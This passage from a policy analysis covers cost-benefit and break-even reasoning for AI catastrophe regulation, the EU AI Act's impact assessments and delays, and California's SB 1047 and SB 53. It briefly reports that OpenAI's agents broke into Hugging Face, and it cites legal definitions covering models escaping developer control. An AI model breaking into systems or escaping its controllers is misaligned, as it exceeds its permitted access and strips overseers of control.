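| Disaster | Loss | What the rule must achieve each year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | $0.65 billion | Prevent about 15 disasters |
| $1 billion in damage | $1 billion | Prevent 10 disasters |
| 10,000 deaths | $130 billion | Cut the chance by 1 in 13 |
| 1 million deaths | $13 trillion | Cut the chance by 1 in 1,300 |
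| 34 million deaths | $442 trillion | Cut the chance by 1 in 44,200 |
| 340 million deaths | $4,420 trillion | Cut the chance by 1 in 442,000 |

The first two rows use the thresholds in California's law. A $10 billion rule aimed only at disasters of that size is worthwhile only if such disasters would otherwise happen about once a month. If the same rule is meant to prevent extinction, it is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk by an amount too small to measure. The required effect differs by a factor of almost 7 million between the top and bottom rows, far more than any plausible disagreement about the value of a life or the cost of compliance could produce.

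The requirement in the bottom row looks modest under the 2022 tournament forecasts, though their reliability is disputed. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI, spread evenly to 2100, is about 1 in 2,600 a year, so the rule would have to remove 0.6% of the risk. The superforecasters' median is about 1 in 20,000 a year, so the rule would have to remove roughly 5%. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million a year would reject the rule even if it eliminated that risk.

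Brian Jackson and David Frelinger take a similar approach in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, an October 2025 report from RAND, a US research organisation. They explore what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI disasters to justify the costs. They based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with losses ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more.

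Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, says that even the largest of these incidents fall well short of a national catastrophe, but argues that such incidents could become a regular part of life. AI agents are entering systems so complex and tightly connected that some accidents may be inevitable, and many moderate losses can add up to a very large one. The $10 billion rule would also break even if it prevented 1,000 incidents a year costing $10 million each. Regulators could make a claim like that without estimating the probability of extinction, and they could check it against incident reports.

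### The case based on people alive today

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophe even if future generations count for nothing. They don't rely on the argument, made by some philosophers, that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives.

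They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their estimates for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a 17% risk over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is steady. Because such an event would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

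Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures costing up to $400 billion over ten years, which they believe would cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, puts the benefit at $1.27 trillion. Even if the whole benefit arrived at the end of the ten years and were discounted at 7% a year, it would be worth $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

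The weakest number is the estimated 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley say that, across a vast set of possible worlds that fit the available evidence, the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they do not derive it from evidence about the individual measures. On their most cautious assumptions, the package would fail the cost-benefit test if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points. The plausibility of a 0.1-point reduction also depends on the baseline risk. It is about a twentieth of their 1.85% baseline, but if the real risk were 0.185%, the measures would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same reduction.

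The package is also of little help in judging restrictions on AI companies. Most of the money would go to pandemic defences, and at most $10 billion would go to research on AI safety and governance. At the cautious valuation, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk of catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. Research funding can pass a cost-benefit test more easily because it does not delay useful products the way a limit on development could.

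Shulman and Thornley have a second argument for pandemics that doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 may have cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics as bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting that 1% yearly risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost. The same argument can't be made for AI because it has no comparable record of past disasters.

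Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. The model's main equation is

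*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of GDP to spend, *η* is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With low values of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *v*, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the best level of spending is about 1.8% of GDP.

The equation multiplies its terms, so spending should be zero if either the risk or the effectiveness is zero. Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where Jones teaches, reports that across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending was slightly more than 8% of GDP overall, but zero in about a third of them.

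### Growth against extinction

Critics of regulation can fairly object that these calculations largely leave out what people would lose if AI arrived later. Growiec and Prettner (2026) focus on that loss in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and chooses between two futures. Without AI that can replace all human labour, the economy keeps growing at 1.75% a year. With it, growth might reach 30% a year, but the AI might also kill everyone immediately. They calculate the probability of extinction at which the planner would be indifferent between the two futures.

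The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Growiec and Prettner measure the well-being that people get from consumption *C* as

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−*θ*) − 1) / (1 − *θ*)

where *θ* is known as risk aversion. At *θ* = 1 the formula becomes a logarithm, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling that no amount of wealth can break through. Extinction counts as zero. The table gives results for 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%. The last column covers a different bargain, in which extinction is certain but comes later.

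| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Shortest acceptable wait before certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | About 1 in 87,000 | 379 years |

(For a risk aversion of 1.5, the paper's text gives the acceptable risk as 0.0028%, but its table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

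Growiec and Prettner think risk-aversion values above 1 fit most of the evidence on how people behave, and conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. At 1.5, the acceptable risk is slightly below the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and less than a tenth of the experts' 3%, so the planner would refuse the gamble on either estimate. At 1, the planner would accept it on both. Estimates of risk aversion come from ordinary choices about work, saving and insurance, and Growiec and Prettner warn that it is unclear whether those choices are any evidence of humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

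The acceptable risk depends nearly as much on a less obvious assumption, the ratio of current consumption to the minimum needed to survive. The published results imply a ratio of about 47,000. With that ratio and a risk aversion of 1.5, people already have about 99.5% of the well-being that wealth could ever give them, so even extraordinary growth could add almost nothing. If the ratio were 100, the same equations would put the acceptable risk at about 6%, and the planner would take the gamble given the experts' estimate.

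Another limitation of the model is that the planner can only have the new AI now or never. A typical safety rule would instead delay the AI, perhaps by a year or two, and aim to make it less dangerous.

### What a delay would cost

Delaying AI can make the rule in the break-even example much harder to justify. Suppose the $10 billion rule keeps AI a year behind where it would otherwise be, and that AI would add an extra 1% to national output every year. The country then produces about $300 billion less each year, which brings the rule's total cost to $310 billion. To break even, the rule has to cut the yearly chance of everyone's death by about 1 in 14,000. On the experts' forecast, that means removing 18% of the risk. On the superforecasters' forecast, the rule could not break even, because the whole risk is smaller than the reduction it needs.

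A dispute about whether a rule slows AI can therefore matter more than one about compliance costs. If slower AI means slower medical research, the lost benefits can also include lives, which a fair analysis would value at the same $13 million each.

Jackson partly answers the objection that such rules would reduce growth by pointing to the cost of accidents. A country's gain from AI is the benefit left after paying for the damage, so a country that adopts AI more slowly but manages the risks well could end up ahead of one that moved first. A rule that prevented expensive failures might therefore preserve some of the growth that its critics expect it to destroy. Jackson illustrates this with hypothetical scenarios and does not estimate how likely each one is.

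### Very small chances of very large losses

Critics often complain that calculations like these let a big enough disaster justify almost anything. If the loss is practically infinite, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it would outweigh every hospital and school in the country.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis largely avoids this problem because it counts a limited number of people. A one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance that all Americans die is worth about $4.4 million, enough to pay for a small research project. The complaint is stronger if future generations count equally. If a million billion future people are each valued at $13 million, with no discounting, the same reduction is worth $13 trillion.

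Shulman and Thornley agree that this second calculation goes too far for a democratic government. A state that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. A drawback of their own approach is that it treats the death of everyone as only slightly worse than the death of almost everyone. Livermore objects to this because adding up the value of each living person leaves out everyone who would then never be born.

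A different remedy is to treat very small risks as zero. According to Phillips-Robins, some agencies do this, and the Supreme Court has allowed it in some circumstances. But a cut-off can hide a benefit large enough to justify a rule. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 200,000 and the $10 billion rule would halve it. The reduction, 1 in 400,000, is just enough to justify the cost, but an agency that ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000 would record no benefit. Phillips-Robins recommends that agencies not dismiss a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary line.

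A harder problem is that nobody could observe whether a rule had reduced a risk by 1 in 442,000. An opponent could claim with equal confidence that the rule had raised the risk by the same amount, perhaps by helping a less careful foreign developer to take the lead. Because extinction would be such a large loss, even a tiny change in its probability matters, whether the rule raises or lowers it. Supporters therefore need evidence that the rule lowers the risk before they can use the size of the disaster to justify it.

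### Estimating what a rule achieves

A rule's effect is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. Both risks are uncertain, and the difference may be much smaller than the error in either estimate. There is little evidence on how well particular measures work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) describe the effectiveness of legal and policy safeguards as uncertain in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, and they surveyed 24 US experts to identify the most promising ones. Such a panel can rank the options, but its rankings are opinions about laws that mostly have not been tried.

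Break-even analysis makes the task easier because officials only have to decide whether a rule's effect is above or below a threshold. They can also measure an earlier step on the path to catastrophe. If a rule requires safeguards against help with biological weapons, testers can compare how often novices get useful answers before and after it takes effect. A fall from 40% to 4% would show that the rule had changed that step, but not how many attacks it had prevented. No similar measurement exists yet for most of the steps that lead to a loss of control.

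### Calculation or precaution

If the numbers are this weak, a government might prefer to act without them, on the precautionary principle. Supporters of this approach often appeal to "deep uncertainty", where nobody can give meaningful probabilities. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King put pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots" in this category, and think people can discuss them only through stories.

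Phillips-Robins replies that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. A commuter who says nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow may still take the train, which makes sense only if the chance seems very small. Officials are in the same position, because leaving AI unregulated is also a decision.

Taking the train shows only that the commuter puts the risk below some level, not that they have a particular number in mind. But a break-even test needs no more than that. An official who approves or rejects the $10 billion rule to prevent extinction is judging whether it cuts the yearly risk by more than 1 in 442,000. Stating the threshold lets other people challenge that judgement.

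Phillips-Robins also makes the usual objection that the principle is indeterminate, since a ban can be as risky as the technology it prohibits. A pause in AI development, for example, might leave the world without the means to stop an engineered pandemic. Officials would then have to compare the two dangers, which again means weighing probabilities. Another reason to keep cost-benefit analysis is that it is so entrenched in Washington that trying to replace it would probably fail.

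Phillips-Robins argues that when a conclusion depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, the agency should also explain in words why it believes the rule would work. For a cheap, reversible measure, precaution may still be a better guide than cost-benefit analysis, because a long analysis could cost more than the rule.

### How a cost-benefit test could stop an AI rule

OIRA rarely blocks a rule outright. Agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during its review, and the reasons are often political. An agency may also weaken a draft before review because it expects objections, which leaves no public trace.

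Opponents challenge almost every major rule in court, and about 30% of the challenged rules fail. Courts decide most of these cases on procedure or legal authority, since judges generally accept a disputed assumption if the agency has given a sensible reason for it. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under Obama, has suggested that a $600 million rule to prevent financial crises could survive even if nobody had put a figure on its benefits. Judges might be as lenient with an AI rule, but it would be more vulnerable to a challenge over the agency's legal authority. In 2022 the Supreme Court began to require clear permission from Congress for certain far-reaching rules, and in 2024 it stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

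The test could do more damage by leaving the benefit unquantified. Companies can document the salaries, computing time and delays that a rule would impose, but the rule's main benefit depends on a contested probability. An agency afraid to defend an estimate of that probability may describe the benefit only in words. Its summary would then show a cost of $10 billion and no figure for the benefit, which critics would treat as zero. An agency that did give numbers could still lose the argument if reviewers insisted on counting only the kind of disaster in the table's first two rows, for which insurers and courts have records of losses.

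Trump's order of January 2025 added an obstacle that applies regardless of a rule's benefits. For each new rule, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and savings from repealed rules must offset the new rule's costs. An AI rule that cost $10 billion and prevented $100 billion in losses would still need $10 billion in savings from repealed rules. An agency created to regulate AI would have no existing rules to repeal.

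These requirements apply to federal agencies. Congress and the state legislatures can enact AI laws without passing any of them.

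## The EU AI Act and its impact assessments

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, normally publishes an impact assessment with each major proposal, and it did so for the AI Act in April 2021. That assessment dealt with uses of AI such as sorting job applications. Negotiators agreed on the rules for frontier AI in December 2023, and it appears that no official impact assessment of those rules was published before the Act became law in 2024.

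### Five options in 2021

Most of the Act sorts AI by how people use it. It bans a few practices and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software or AI that runs a safety feature in a medical device. Before selling such a system in the EU, a company must meet requirements on data, documentation, information for users, human oversight and accuracy.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared this approach with four others.

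| Option | Highest cost of compliance in 2025 | Cost of checking compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | €0 to €3 billion | None |
| 2. Separate rules for particular uses | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3. Compulsory rules for high-risk uses | €100–500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+. Option 3, with voluntary codes for other uses | €100–500 million, or up to €3 billion with the voluntary part | Slightly above €100 million |
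| 4. Compulsory rules for all AI | About €3 billion | €1–3 billion |

The Commission chose option 3+. It rejected option 4 because most of the extra cost would fall on uses that posed little risk.

To reach these figures, the Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements would cost a supplier about €10,000, but companies would do roughly a third of the work anyway, so the added cost was €6,000 to €7,000. The Commission treated this as 4–5% of the development cost and applied that percentage to the highest forecast of EU investment in AI for 2025, €65 billion. That gave about €3 billion if the rules covered all AI. It then assumed that only 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

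This last assumption cuts the estimated cost by at least 85%, but little evidence supported it. The European Commission acknowledged that it could not estimate the costs precisely, because legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. It reasoned that a category meant for exceptional cases should cover no more than 15%. If the true share were 50%, the same method would give €1.5 billion.

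Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thought the Act's definition of high-risk AI was too broad for such a low share of systems to fall under it. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022), he called for Parliament's own impact assessment unit to prepare a substitute assessment.

### Costs in euros and benefits in words

The Commission did not quantify the harm that its preferred option would prevent. In a summary table, it listed "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as the first benefit and wrote "Not quantifiable" beside it. It scored the options with plus signs, from one for "partially better" than doing nothing to three for "much better". It also claimed to judge each option's efficiency by its ratio of costs to benefits, but calculating that ratio requires a number for the benefits.

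The assessment does cite one large benefit in a footnote. A study for the European Parliament suggested that common EU rules on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with separate national rules. The gain comes from having one set of rules instead of 27, and the estimate doesn't measure how many people the rules would protect.

Officials could have done a break-even analysis. Compliance and checking together would cost at most about €600 million in 2025. At €10 million per life, the rules would break even if they prevented 60 deaths that year, or other harms of equal value. Officials could then have discussed whether that was plausible. The analysis would still have been difficult, because much of the harm is discrimination or unfair decisions, which have no agreed price.

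The European Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews impact assessments before publication. *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains two opinions on the assessment for the AI Act. The Board rejected the draft assessment after a meeting in December 2020. It wanted a firmer justification for the banned practices and the list of high-risk systems, and a clearer account of the costs for small firms. The Board approved a revised draft in March 2021 but complained that the Commission had still not justified its cost figures or given their sources. The Board did not ask in either opinion for an estimate of the harm that the Act would prevent.

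Critics outside the Commission also focused on costs. The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, used the Commission's assessment to argue that the Act would be expensive. According to Tech Monitor, the think tank put the cost at more than €10 billion a year by 2025 and predicted that AI investment in Europe would fall by 20%. A Commission official replied that the think tank had greatly overestimated how many systems the rules would cover.

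The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the internal procedures that companies use to control how they make a product. The Center for Data Innovation said that a small firm could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute that had worked on the Commission's cost study, traced the figure to its own estimate that an entirely new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS pointed out that a company pays the full amount only if it doesn't already have a system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff had left this cost out because most companies making AI already had one.

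Both figures can be right for different companies. An established maker of medical devices might pay €7,000, while a start-up selling its first recruitment tool might pay 30 to 50 times as much. The Board's concern about small firms was that an average does not show this difference.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The 2021 proposal regulated each high-risk system according to its intended purpose. This suits a tool for sorting job applications, but a model such as GPT-4 can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. Member states began discussing such general-purpose AI in late 2021, and the Council, which represents their governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT.

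The Council proposed delaying the high-risk requirements for general-purpose AI until the Commission had worked out how to adapt them, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. In June 2023 the European Parliament wrote duties for "foundation models" directly into its version of the Act, including a duty to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties, arguing that companies should follow codes of conduct instead.

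Negotiators settled on two levels of duty in December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Because these duties were written directly into the Act, the Council's plan for a detailed impact assessment was dropped.

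Under a 2016 EU agreement on law-making, Parliament and the Council carry out impact assessments of their own substantial amendments when they consider it "appropriate and necessary". Neither appears to have published one for the new rules on general-purpose AI.

The 2021 assessment did not estimate the effects of rules for the largest AI models. Its calculations are based on a system that costs €170,000 to develop, while those models already cost tens of millions of euros or more to train. None of its five options included separate duties for their developers. The EU therefore adopted its main rules on catastrophic AI risk without an official estimate of the probability or severity of the harm, or of the rules' costs and benefits.

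### Systemic risk and the number 10^25

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This category is much broader than catastrophic risk. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and the examples in the Act's recitals, or introductory notes, range from chemical and biological weapons and loss of control to disinformation and discrimination.

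A model falls into the category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once a developer has used more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations to train the model. A chip performing 400 trillion operations a second would take about 800 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would take about a month. A developer whose model passes this threshold must tell the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account factors such as test results and the number of business users.

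The published reasons for the 10^25 threshold are brief. The recitals describe computation as one useful approximation of what a model can do and state that the threshold is expected to change as technology improves. In questions and answers published in December 2023, the Commission added that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It said extra duties were reasonable because nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough.

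That explains why the Commission wanted a threshold just below the leading models of 2023, but it doesn't show that danger begins there. In October 2023 a US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's, and an argument based only on computation could support either number. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but its threshold measures only the computation used to train a model.

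Some arbitrariness is hard to avoid, and the threshold has practical advantages. Developers can estimate computation before training begins but can test capabilities only afterwards. The exact number also matters less if crossing it mainly triggers a closer look. But training computation has become a less reliable guide to capabilities, so the Commission will probably need its power to designate models below the threshold.

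### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but gives few details. The Commission asked 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead drafting of a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on systemic risk.

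Under that chapter, a developer first identifies the risks its model could pose. It must look for risks beyond the four that are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it writes scenarios for how the model could lead to harm.

The developer then gathers evidence, including the results of tests on the AI model, and builds a risk model from the scenarios. The methods must be at least "state of the art". Next, the developer estimates the probability and severity of the harm. This is close to nuclear engineers' approach, but the Code lets developers express the estimate in numbers, words or both. They may give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or just a label such as "moderate" or a grid entry such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

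Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it has set and justified in advance. These are normally tiers based on the model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie beyond what the model can currently do, and the developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it or hold the model back.

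The Code requires capability thresholds and makes risk thresholds optional. It sets no maximum probability for any harm. One company could accept a 1% yearly chance that its model contributes to 1,000 deaths, another could accept only a 1 in 100,000 chance, and both could call their risk "low". A regulator reading both reports might not notice that the first company's limit was a thousand times looser.

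The Code is more exact about what developers can observe or plan for. They must give a range of dates or a probability distribution for when they expect to build a model that reaches the next tier, and explain their assumptions. They must file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

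Allowing developers to describe risk in words rather than numbers was defensible in July 2025. SaferAI's detailed models of AI-assisted cybercrime came out five months later, and their estimates of the damage varied widely. Requiring a percentage for loss of control would mostly have produced guesses that looked precise. The phrase "state of the art" also leaves room for stricter practice. If numerical modelling of cyber risk becomes reliable, the Commission could expect developers to use it without waiting for a new law.

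### Later dates for high-risk AI

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules and did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on particular practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
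| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, test it and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

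The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set the new dates for high-risk AI. This package of amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the old rules would have applied. The rules were delayed because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that set out how companies can comply, and several countries had not appointed the authorities that check compliance. Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), describes the same bottlenecks and says they made compliance more burdensome than expected.

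The 16-month delay increases the number of high-risk systems that may never have to comply with the rules. A company that puts a system on the market before the rules apply can go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

The amendments strengthened supervision in one respect by giving the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The Office can inspect premises, seal records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. But the amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by a binding act, and the European Parliament and Council stress in the recitals that the codes have "limited legal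 effect".

### An estimate of savings

The European Commission published no impact assessment for these changes. In its original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), it called them technical and said there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". It estimated that they would save €297 million to €433 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which took the place of an assessment, makes that claim hard to accept. It records that businesses had suggested several delays, which officials could have compared. Some wanted the rules to start on time with a year free of penalties, others wanted to wait 6 to 24 months after the standards were ready, and others preferred separate dates for each industry.

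The fullest criticism is *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank. It argues that the Commission counted savings but not costs, and never examined how a delay would affect the people the rules were meant to protect. The Commission had not valued the benefits of the high-risk rules in its 2021 assessment or since, so it had no figure for the benefits lost by postponing them.

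Some of the estimated savings no longer match the law either. The Jacques Delors Centre reports that the Commission expected companies to save €222.75 million a year because they would no longer have to ensure that their staff understood AI. That is at least half of the estimated total. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker version of the duty, so companies will save less. They also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which the Commission's estimates left out because it was not in the proposal.

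Almost all the NGOs that answered the Commission's consultation opposed the delay, warning that it would discourage companies from investing in compliance. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International and other groups, called the amendments a "rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". The EU's data protection authorities feared that later dates could weaken fundamental rights. Francine Cunningham, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, told Euronews (2025) that the process bypassed the usual impact assessments and consultations. Her claim about consultations is too strong, because the Commission received more than 500 responses to a call for evidence that autumn.

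The procedure may also carry a legal risk. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the EU's top court doesn't always require a formal impact assessment, but expects legislators to have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, criticised the Commission for skipping parts of its own procedure in three other cases, on corporate sustainability, farming and migrant smuggling (*Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*). The finding did not cover the AI amendments, though the complaint about them is similar.

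### Too heavy or too late

Business critics say that the Act regulates too much that is harmless. They reasonably argue that it is less risk-based than it claims to be, because a system usually becomes high-risk by appearing on a list of uses, regardless of the measured chance that it will hurt someone. The Act does exempt systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. Several large businesses, mostly from outside Europe, also asked the Commission to revise the threshold for systemic risk, but the 2026 amendments left it at 10^25.

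People who fear a catastrophe complain that the Act is taking effect too slowly. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply 28 months after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. Fines became possible 12 months later, after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The EU still acted quickly by its own standards, since the original high-risk rules will take more than six and a half years from proposal to application.

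The more serious weakness is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. Signatories of the Code promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, but a company could keep its most capable model in-house and use it to automate its own research without offering it to European customers. The 22 researchers who wrote about automated AI research in September 2026 were most worried about this use, and the Act does not include the limit they discussed on the pace of progress.

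These two groups of critics mostly address different parts of the Act. The cost estimates disputed since 2021 concern thousands of companies that make or use high-risk systems, while the rules on systemic risk apply to a small number of developers, many of which had promised similar safety work before the Act required it. Relaxing the rules for recruitment software would barely increase the risk of catastrophe, and stricter tests for frontier models would cost a small recruitment firm almost nothing directly. The 2026 amendments partly followed this division, though the EU chose this approach without estimating its effect on either kind of risk.

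## State laws in California and New York, and the 2026 city hearing

California's legislature passed its first bill on catastrophic AI risk in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, asking for better evidence, and signed a milder law a year later. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025. Both laws require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, but neither sets a minimum probability for the risks it covers. In October 2026 the speaker of the New York City Council asked four AI companies how large the danger was, and none gave a number.

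### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, called it a "light touch" measure in an interview broadcast by Connecticut Public (2024). He said the large AI companies had already promised to do the safety tests it required.

Besides testing, the final version of the bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to pay for an outside audit every year. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes, or something comparably serious. The bill set no probability above which a risk became unreasonable. Developers would have had to judge that themselves, and courts might later have disagreed.

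OpenAI and the prominent Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill. Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs, but did not quantify either.

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He argued that a small specialised model could be just as dangerous as a large one, and that a large model would face strict rules even for trivial tasks. He also rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he seems to have meant evidence of how the technology is developing.

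Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which makes his standard of evidence hard to apply. A study of trends could show that models were getting better at virology or hacking, but it could not show how often those abilities would lead to mass deaths. Newsom also applied the standard only to the risks, giving no estimate of what the bill would cost developers or how much useful innovation it would prevent.

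### What the governor's experts advised

Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead a group of experts. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, took a broader view of evidence than Newsom had in his veto, arguing that legislators could rely on modelling, simulations and the history of other industries as well as on harm that had already happened. The group gave one example from nuclear weapons, that nobody needs to see one explode to know that it would do enormous damage. But physicists can calculate the explosion from theory, and AI researchers have no such theory for a catastrophe.

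The experts recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and tests, that the state protect whistleblowers and outside testers, and that someone collect reports of serious incidents. They also advised against using computing power alone to decide which models to regulate. Nearly all of these recommendations are what Casper and colleagues call process rules, not limits on what developers may release.

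The group thought the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown in the three months since its March draft. It concluded that doing nothing could have extremely serious consequences if the most worried people were right, but admitted that it did not know whether they were. It did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe or the cost of its proposals. Newsom had asked for an empirical analysis, but the group mainly argued for collecting the data that such an analysis would need.

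A background paper for a California State Assembly hearing described the risks from frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment but potentially catastrophic or even existential. It raised the question of how the legislature should weigh them.

### Fifty deaths and no odds

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, 33 months after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Its definition of catastrophic risk has three parts:

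- The risk must be "foreseeable and material".
- The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

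Because the definition requires a "single incident," it would exclude a thousand AI-assisted ransomware attacks costing $2 million each, even though they would do $2 billion in damage together. It would also exclude a gradual handover of power to machines in which nobody is hurt on any particular day. The definition also makes no distinction between 51 serious injuries and the end of humanity.

It also sets a threshold for severity but not for probability. "Foreseeable and material" excludes purely fanciful risks, but a developer can't tell from the phrase whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 51 deaths is material. Lawyers are used to such phrases, since negligence law has long worked without stating how likely an accident must be before a careful person would prevent it. But judges and juries in negligence cases can compare the accident before them with thousands of earlier ones, such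 as car crashes and falling bricks.

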